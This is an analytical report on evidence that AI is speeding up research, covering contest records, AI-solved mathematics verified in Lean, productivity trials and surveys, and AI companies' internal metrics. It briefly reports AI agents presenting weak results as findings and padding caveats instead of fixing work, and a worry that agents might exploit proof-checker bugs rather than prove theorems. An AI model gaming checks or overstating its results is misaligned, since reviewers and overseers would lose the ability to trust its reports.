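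nanoGPT is harder to read. Its five AI-credited improvements account for a fairly small share of the progress, but METR thinks unreported AI use could have contributed to the pickup in late 2025. The contest also has a fast baseline. One estimate puts the total gain from 2019 to 2026 at about 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, and an AI that contributed a few percent would be invisible against that.

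The flat series are puzzling because AI systems do well when researchers apply them to optimisation problems. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported improving the best known result on all five problems they tried, at trivial cost. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a larger trial in which mathematicians gave Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians noted that an expert might have reached any one of these results within months. Perhaps nobody had spent months on these problems, whereas many people had already worked on the public contests.

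### Why some fields sped up and others did not

METR offers four explanations for the difference between fields, without choosing among them.

The first is spending. In April 2026 Anthropic promised up to $100 million in AI credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and fear of AI-equipped attackers may have led people to pay for more searches of the ordinary kind. Discovery would then have sped up because effort rose, possibly with no change in research productivity. But money alone does not seem to be enough. METR quotes Jerry Tworek's observation that people had spent a great many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on nanoGPT with little to show for it.

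Some tasks may also be easier for AI. Quick feedback cannot fully explain the difference between vulnerability counts and speed records, because timing a faster algorithm is as quick as confirming a security flaw with a crash. The way each series counts success probably matters more. A large program contains many separate flaws, so ten people can find ten of them in a week and the count rises by ten. If ten people find ten ways to speed up the same step of a calculation, the record may improve only once. The same increase in useful work would then look much larger in vulnerability counts than in speed records.

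Secrecy is a plausible explanation for methods of training AI models, because companies have strong reasons to hide them. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, which could hold back outsiders. But secrecy is unlikely to explain the case of Stockfish, because its code is open to everyone.

The last explanation is poor data, since missed or misdated discoveries tend to make a change in the trend look smaller. This might apply to MIPLIB, whose maintainers publish improvements in batches. It doesn't explain the Stockfish result either, because Stockfish has better data than any vulnerability count. For Stockfish, at least, the most likely explanation is that AI had not yet made much difference.

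### Mathematics up to December 2026

METR concluded in August that mathematics had probably accelerated, based partly on lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, though it called that evidence weak. Two much larger results followed in the autumn. The table combines METR's tallies with those results.

| List | Problems | Solved before 2026 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting parts | 12 with clear dates, the last in 1998 | Riemann hypothesis |
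| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 4 | Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes, Riemann hypothesis |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | Navier–Stokes, Riemann hypothesis |
| Ben Green's open problems (2018) | 101 | 13 | 3 by August, one of them only in part |
| The Open Problems Project, in geometry | 78 | 17 | None by August |

Green's list has the best baseline of the five. Mathematicians solved 13 of its problems between 2019 and 2025, or about 2% of the open problems a year. In the first eight months of 2026, three out of 88 were solved, or about 5% a year. If solutions arrived at random at the old pace, the chance of seeing three or more in that time would be about one in eight, so METR was right to call this weak evidence.

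The Millennium list is very short, but the change there is harder to dismiss. At its old rate of one solution in 25 years, the chance of two or more in a single year would be about one in 1,300. That rate is a rough guess because it is based on a single event, but even if the true rate were three times as high, the chance would be below 1%. However, because the lists overlap, the six entries in the top three rows come from only three results and are not six separate signs of an acceleration.

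The year's first famous result was a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had found it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main website of Erdős's problems, had already listed the problem among the ten most important in April. Next, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

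In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) date OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem to 8 September. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's model proved that they can. The Millennium Prize version allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that the equations can break down even without such a force.

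On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

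The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced all lie on a single line. Analysts can track the share of these zeros that mathematicians have proved to lie there. Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude raised this share from 41.6% to 67.2% in August. One of OpenAI's October papers took a different approach and ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis made with Claude, which brought the share to 100% a little over three months after the August result.

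### Machine-checked proofs as a quality filter

Alpöge's proof exists only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. No referee could read that, but volunteers verified the code in about a day. They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before:

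1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one.
4. The proof does not exploit a bug in Lean.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed all four checks, as the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the statements, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

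Formal verification in Lean is a much stricter filter than peer review, and it lowers the count considerably. OpenAI's October release included 722 papers, 372 problems, about 234 full solutions and about 156 results with a complete Lean certificate. Padding and persuasive prose cannot help a false theorem pass, but a trivial theorem passes as easily as a deep one, so the filter removes errors without measuring importance.

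The first test still needs people, and it is hardest for obscure problems. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but for most conjectures someone has to write one, and an expert has to confirm that it matches the original. Four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed this for OpenAI's results, and Buzzard noted in mid-November that many of them had not yet gone through the four tests.

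A valid certificate also does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem holds, but the paper may not correctly explain why.

Proof checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof.

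### What fixed lists miss

Lists of checkable results exist mainly in fields where results are easy to check. METR notes that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively and have no single number to track. AI developers can also train models most easily on tasks with automatic checks, so these lists probably cover the fields where AI is strongest, and a surge in solved conjectures is poor evidence about cancer research. Within mathematics, the bias toward easily checked results seems smaller than one might expect, since counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to verify, made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results.

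Solution dates are unreliable too. METR dated each solved Erdős problem by the year of the paper that Bloom's website cites, although Bloom warns that the site does not record when people found solutions. The resulting series rises in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain, and again in 2026. A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions that Bloom did not know about, which is useful but does not add to the rate of discovery. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts.

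Companies also decide when to publish. OpenAI released all its October results on one day, regardless of when the model found them, so a monthly chart would show a spike followed by a sharp drop. Release dates distort yearly totals less.

The easiest problems on any list tend to be solved first, as in the apple-picking model, so success rates depend heavily on which problems people try. OpenAI's model produced a result on about 9% of the problems in October. The company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician whom METR quotes, predicted in August that about 99% of current mathematical questions would have answers by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

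That calculation is possible only because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not done so in August, when it said that each of its ten results cost less than $2,000. Without that number, readers can't tell whether ten successes came from twelve attempts or a thousand, which would be very different achievements.

AI companies also choose famous targets. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, effort that few other problems will receive. Lists of famous problems may therefore exaggerate how fast the typical open question is being solved. The much less famous Open Problems Project had recorded no solutions in 2026 by August, and its recent rate of solutions was lower than before 2010. Analysts could follow a random sample of obscure problems alongside the famous ones. If both solution rates rise, the choice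 of targets cannot be the main cause.

### Whether solving problems measures understanding

Many mathematicians object to measuring progress by counting solved problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, which is understanding. Liu (2026) explains their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. In the past, solving a famous problem usually produced new methods or concepts, which mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying until students could learn them. AI companies treat the number of solved problems as a benchmark, so the proxy has become a target. The signatories fear that a rapid supply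 of true-or-false answers will harm the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example a few days before it was solved. The answer itself would change little for engineers and weather forecasters, who already know how well their fluid simulations work. Mathematicians valued the problem for the ideas they expected to develop while solving it, and an AI solution could spoil it for that purpose.

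More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with it, arguing that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of people will likewise interpret AI proofs.

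The medallists have a strong objection to treating solved problems as a measure of mathematical understanding. Until recently, people could rarely settle a famous conjecture without a new idea, so solutions and understanding grew together. If AI has weakened that link, comparing the rate of solutions in 2026 with that of earlier decades will overstate how much understanding has grown.

Counts of checkable results are still a useful proxy, because how fast people and machines settle hard questions matters in itself. A security flaw lets attackers in whether or not anyone understands the theory behind it, and a faster training method produces better AI even if nobody knows why it works. So for judging whether a takeoff has begun, it matters more that results work than that people understand them.

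Analysts can also measure understanding by recording when each problem gets a solution, a machine-checked proof and an explanation that specialists can follow. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from November by how far mathematicians had "digested" them. One, on a simpler set of fluid equations, already had a human-readable proof. The new Navier–Stokes paper had a clear strategy but needed proper rewriting, and the Riemann proof existed only as code. If the delay between solution and explanation keeps growing, problem-solving has sped up more than understanding has.

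## Experiments, surveys and usage logs

Solved problems and broken records appear only once the work is finished. Researchers can get earlier evidence by timing people as they work, asking them how much AI helps, or studying what they ask chatbots to do. Most of this evidence measures what people do or believe rather than the knowledge they produce, and people can be badly wrong about how much faster AI makes them.

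### Trials that give AI to some people and not others

The best-known example of this error comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

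The slowdown finding is out of date, because it came from a few unusually expert people using early-2025 tools. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect participants believed the tools had and the measured effect still matters, because so much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because the trial had begun to lose the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to join if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI halves the time for five tasks and doesn't change it for five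 others, and developers submit only the second five, the trial will show no effect.

Timing tasks has also become harder because a developer may have several agents running while doing something else. METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

Experimenters can avoid the refusals by recruiting people who don't yet use the tool. Anthropic did this in March 2026, after its baseline survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. It gave 400 researchers, chosen at random from people who had not adopted coding agents, two months of access to its agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), after six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

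Six months is short for social science research, so the extra projects may still become papers. The control group also kept using AI. For instance, 35% used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of the people who received Claude Code. The trial therefore compared people who used AI somewhat more with people who used it somewhat less, which makes any effect harder to see.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and they produced more research than non-adopters. Random assignment has so far produced no such gap in papers, which fits the suspicion that productive people are more likely to adopt AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could therefore overstate the agents' effect. Trials like this one will also run short of recruits as coding agents spread. Regular use among the social scientists in the surveys doubled from 20% in March to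 40% in October.

### Speed, value and progress

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more useful work a person delivers. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

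AI can speed up work by more than it increases the value produced, because people take on different work once AI makes it faster to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done.

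An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Without AI, a researcher would spend all 40 hours of a work week on core research and produce 40 units of value.

| Work done in the week | Hours with AI | Hours by hand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core research | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Dashboards and other extras | 15 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 56 |

The speed gain is 3 times (120 / 40), but the value gain is only 1.4 times (56 / 40). The gain in overall progress may be smaller still. If half of a project is work like this and the other half is waiting for experiments that AI doesn't shorten, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of about 1.17 times. A headline could report any of these three figures for the same week.

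METR's respondents estimated their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by a constant factor, the trend could be right even though the levels are wrong. However, respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and it refers to the same period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial covered different people and a narrower kind of work, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

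There are other reasons to doubt the levels. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

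Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but poor self-assessment may not be the only reason. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that compared people's beliefs about a quantity with measurements of the same quantity for the same people.

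Gains can also shrink between a person's work and a finished product. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this in software, where the volume of code rose far more than the number of versions released for others to use. Suppose programmers write three times as much code, but AI makes the code for each feature 50% longer. They then draft twice as many features. If reviewers and testers can handle only 25% more features than before, users get only 25% more, even though the amount of code has tripled.

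Research has similar stages, and the social science trial shows a gain at one of the earliest, the start of a project. Indicators measured early in the process will tend to show a larger acceleration than those measured at the end, even when both are accurate.

### What the AI companies know about scientists

AI companies can see how scientists use their products long before any resulting paper appears, and three of them published studies of this use in autumn 2026. Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT published the first in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) followed on 5 November, and OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) a day later.

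| Study | Usage data | Survey | Who is over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | 15 million Gemini interactions, from which classifiers picked out scientific work | 637 scientists | Possibly frequent AI users, since recruitment was through online panels |
| Liao and colleagues | Over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists | Asked what they expect AI to do for their field | Academics who joined OpenAI's programme for researchers |
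| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 | 528 scientists | People on personal plans; in the survey, active AI users in the life and health sciences |

All three companies sell AI to researchers and benefit if people believe it speeds up science. They also decide what outsiders can see. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, notes in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* that earlier usage reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and others gave only aggregate results, so nobody else could reanalyse the data. For that reason, Ai2 released the full text of its own users' queries.

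In the Google study, scientists said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. This average is compatible with quite different speed-ups, depending on which work the savings came from. Doing a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours would be a speed-up of 1.2. But scientists also teach, review and sit on committees. Such work takes up 63.4% of their time in a catalogue of research tasks that Anthropic used, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). That would leave about 15 hours for research, and if all 7 hours came out of those, research itself would be running nearly twice as fast.

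Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. According to Codreanu's figures, quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These answers are more useful than the figures for hours saved because they describe a pattern that the bottleneck formula predicts, in which ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them.

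Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, so they were still supervising the work closely. In the survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a broader sample, because the respondents had signed up for OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which offers free access to the company's best models.

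Anthropic compared how often scientists used Claude for each kind of work with how much of their research time that work takes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and the Korean summary give these figures:

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
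| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas and data gathering as the two most important activities for their results, but they used Claude least for these two, relative to the time they take. This may be partly because each session was sorted into a single category, and people often develop ideas in the middle of an analysis. A language model sorted the sessions, and in Anthropic's test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, it chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69%. The broad categories in the table should be more reliable than the individual tasks.

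The logs differ partly because the companies have different products and customers. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code. A rise in research use in one company's logs could therefore mean that scientists are doing more with AI, or only that they have switched from a competitor.

### How Anthropic's scenarios reach 2 and 16

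Anthropic also estimated what AI could do for scientific output. The results, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports them, are multiples of current output:

| Field | AI with current abilities, widely adopted | AI that does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3–4 |

These gains are calculated, not observed. The calculations start from SciNet, the catalogue mentioned above, which splits research into 7,262 tasks and estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each. Lukas Althoff, one of the study's lead authors, built it with Cristian Alamos, using a language model. A language model also rated how well AI could do the tasks. The first scenario assigns AI the work it can already do, which is 27% to 52% of the human hours in a new project, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic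 35页报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. An economic model then calculates how much more research the same budget would pay for.

The results for current AI are close to what the simple bottleneck formula gives if AI does its share of the work instantly and at no cost. Removing 27% of the hours gives 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4, and removing 52% gives 1 / 0.48, or about 2.1. The results in this scenario therefore depend most on the estimated share of hours, which is based on a language model's estimates of what language models can do.

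The second scenario depends more on the work that AI leaves to people. In laboratory fields, physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time, so the plain formula would allow a factor of at most 2.5. Anthropic's figure is higher, presumably because its model lets laboratories change their mix of work. The earlier model by Benjamin Jones, another of the lead authors, also allowed this.

The factor of 16 in computational fields is very sensitive to small amounts of leftover work. Under the plain formula, it means that only about 6% of the original work still needs people. If checking the AI's output took another 6%, the factor would drop to about 8. This is a realistic worry, because scientists in the Google survey already report spending a good part of the time they save on checks.

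Radar Digital notes that the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. The first omission could matter a great deal in AI research, where experiments need expensive chips even when a more capable agent runs them. The second means that doubling output may not double knowledge. The scenarios are best treated as rough upper limits under their stated assumptions. The first scenario is more informative because its assumptions are closer to what AI can do now.

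### Giving agents a whole research question

The 16-fold scenario assumes that AI can do all the intellectual work in a project, including choosing what to try and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this assumption directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They persuaded the researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS, to give each paper's central question to an AI agent and grade the result as conference reviewers would. In what they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer because nobody has published it, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

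One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model for tabular data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

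The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which spotted many of the faults that the human graders later raised. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Such bias could easily lower a paper's score by a point, but it is a less convincing explanation for scores this low. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

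The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. This removes the bias, but acceptance depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in.

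The evaluation covers agents from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models, including Claude Fable 5. The agents in the shadow evaluations did worst at deciding what would count as an answer. The famous problems that AI solved that autumn do not show that it has overcome this weakness, because a conjecture already states precisely what would count as an answer. Higher grades for later models would be an early sign that AI was taking over research judgement as well as engineering. However, each new round will need new unpublished papers and authors willing to spend days reading an AI's attempt at their own question.

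## Evidence from inside AI companies

The AI agents in those tests used public models and had budgets of a few thousand dollars each. AI companies can give their own researchers stronger unreleased models and far more computing power, so AI may speed up their work more than anyone else's. A takeoff would also begin inside these companies, where outsiders can see the least.

### What companies publish and what they keep

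In 2020 OpenAI published the size, design and training data of its GPT-3 model. It left all of these out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold research, because if one publishes a way to halve the cost of training, its rivals get the same saving.

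The number of papers from these companies could therefore fall because researchers are finding more that is worth hiding, or because managers have moved them from research to products. Papers per employee can fall even when output is steady. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so a company that published the same number of papers each year would have seen its papers per employee fall by half or more annually. A six-month embargo lowers the count for the first six months, after which the count returns to its old level but the papers are older when they appear.

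The total can also rise while the most important work stays private. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in one day in October 2026, but none of them helps a competitor train a better model. Analysts would learn more by counting papers on training methods separately. If companies stopped publishing those but continued to publish papers on safety and mathematics, they would probably have decided that their training methods had become more valuable. Even then, the change would reflect managers' opinions rather than measure the pace of research.

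### Metrics that companies could report

Since papers reveal so little, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could track internally. Some concern how well people can oversee AI research. The table lists the metrics most relevant to the speed of that research.

| Metric | What it might show | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of people alone, AI alone and both together | Whether people still add anything | The choice of tasks and participants |
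| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Progress in algorithms and data | Larger training runs |
| Staff surveys | Which tasks AI speeds up | Poor self-assessment, rising expectations |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | AI replacing people | Funding and the job market |
| Use of computing | More computing spent on running AI agents | New security rules |
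| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Larger training runs, higher salaries |
| Actions AI may take without approval | More work done by AI alone | Looser rules that nobody makes use of |

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that sorts what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI system and reviewing its output. A shift towards the last two would be strong evidence of automation. The software can't record how hard people are concentrating or the ideas they have away from their screens, and a shift in how they spend their time isn't a measure of how much faster the research is going.

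The share of spending that goes to computing is easier to calculate but easier to misread. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, so the share is 80%. If it then rents more chips for a bigger training run, raising its computing spending to $9 billion, the share rises to 90% even though AI hasn't taken over any of the researchers' work. If competition for top researchers drove up their pay, the share would fall even if AI was taking over more of the work.

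Headcount is likely to be a late signal of automation. Chan and colleagues, citing the Georgetown workshop, point out that companies may keep hiring until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable at the steps AI cannot yet do. Most of the metrics in the table are what the workshop report calls trailing indicators, and only the trials could give early warning.

The most direct measure of progress is the amount of computing needed to reach a fixed score. But some methods save more computing at larger scale, so a company could record faster progress in algorithms just by buying more chips. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older kind of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger.

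Companies will not publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps release industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate some other figures, such as headcount, from public LinkedIn profiles.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published more of these numbers than most AI companies. It followed its September 2026 report in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which has newer figures for spending and task success.

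| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August |
| Median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices | More than $600 in mid-August | $2,400 in the November report |
| Two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Tracked from January 2025 | Record high in August 2026 |

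None of these indicators measures progress by itself. An agent workday counts the same whether the agent solves a problem or makes no progress. Spending at list prices rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model. Experiments per person rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments without help from AI. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster, but says the link between code volume and research progress is uncertain.

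Task success is more informative, because someone wanted each task done, but it depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement. The September figures, which an AI classifier produced, also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, as it often is in important research.

Results also varied widely around the average. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The bottleneck formula implies that the second kind of task would soon limit the overall speed of research. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an automated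 "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This fits the shadow evaluations, but it is weak evidence because a one-sentence decision may matter more than ten thousand lines of routine code.

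Some of the least precise evidence is also among the most convincing, because nobody had an incentive to game it. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and a team that held office hours for people with broken experiments stopped because attendance had fallen so much. These changes show that AI has eased one bottleneck, getting technical help, but not how much that bottleneck had been slowing research.

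Internal figures can also change for reasons unrelated to research ability. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing went to experiments on other models. An outsider who saw only the Astra figure might have wrongly concluded that research had fallen sharply.

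### From lines of code to research labour

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rise began in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and steepened in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the true gain in productivity is almost certainly smaller.

In a July note, METR (2026) tried to convert this figure into a gain in researchers' overall output. Its economic models put output at 2.75 to 2.91 times its previous level if all code is equally useful, and 2.33 to 2.66 times if AI mainly speeds up less important code. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If coding and all other work contribute equally and their contributions multiply, 8 times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

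The answer depends on what the extra code is worth. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the simple calculation gives a gain of 2. METR also suggests that AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on code they would never have bothered to write before, but that this code may be worth only 5–20% as much as normal code.

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. In February 2026 it used the results to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered the survey weak evidence of that, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

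### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from outsiders who worked inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

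METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most but not all of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

The main public evidence is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

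| Estimate | Growth since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. The third row matters more because if the figure were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. METR offers two possible explanations for the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

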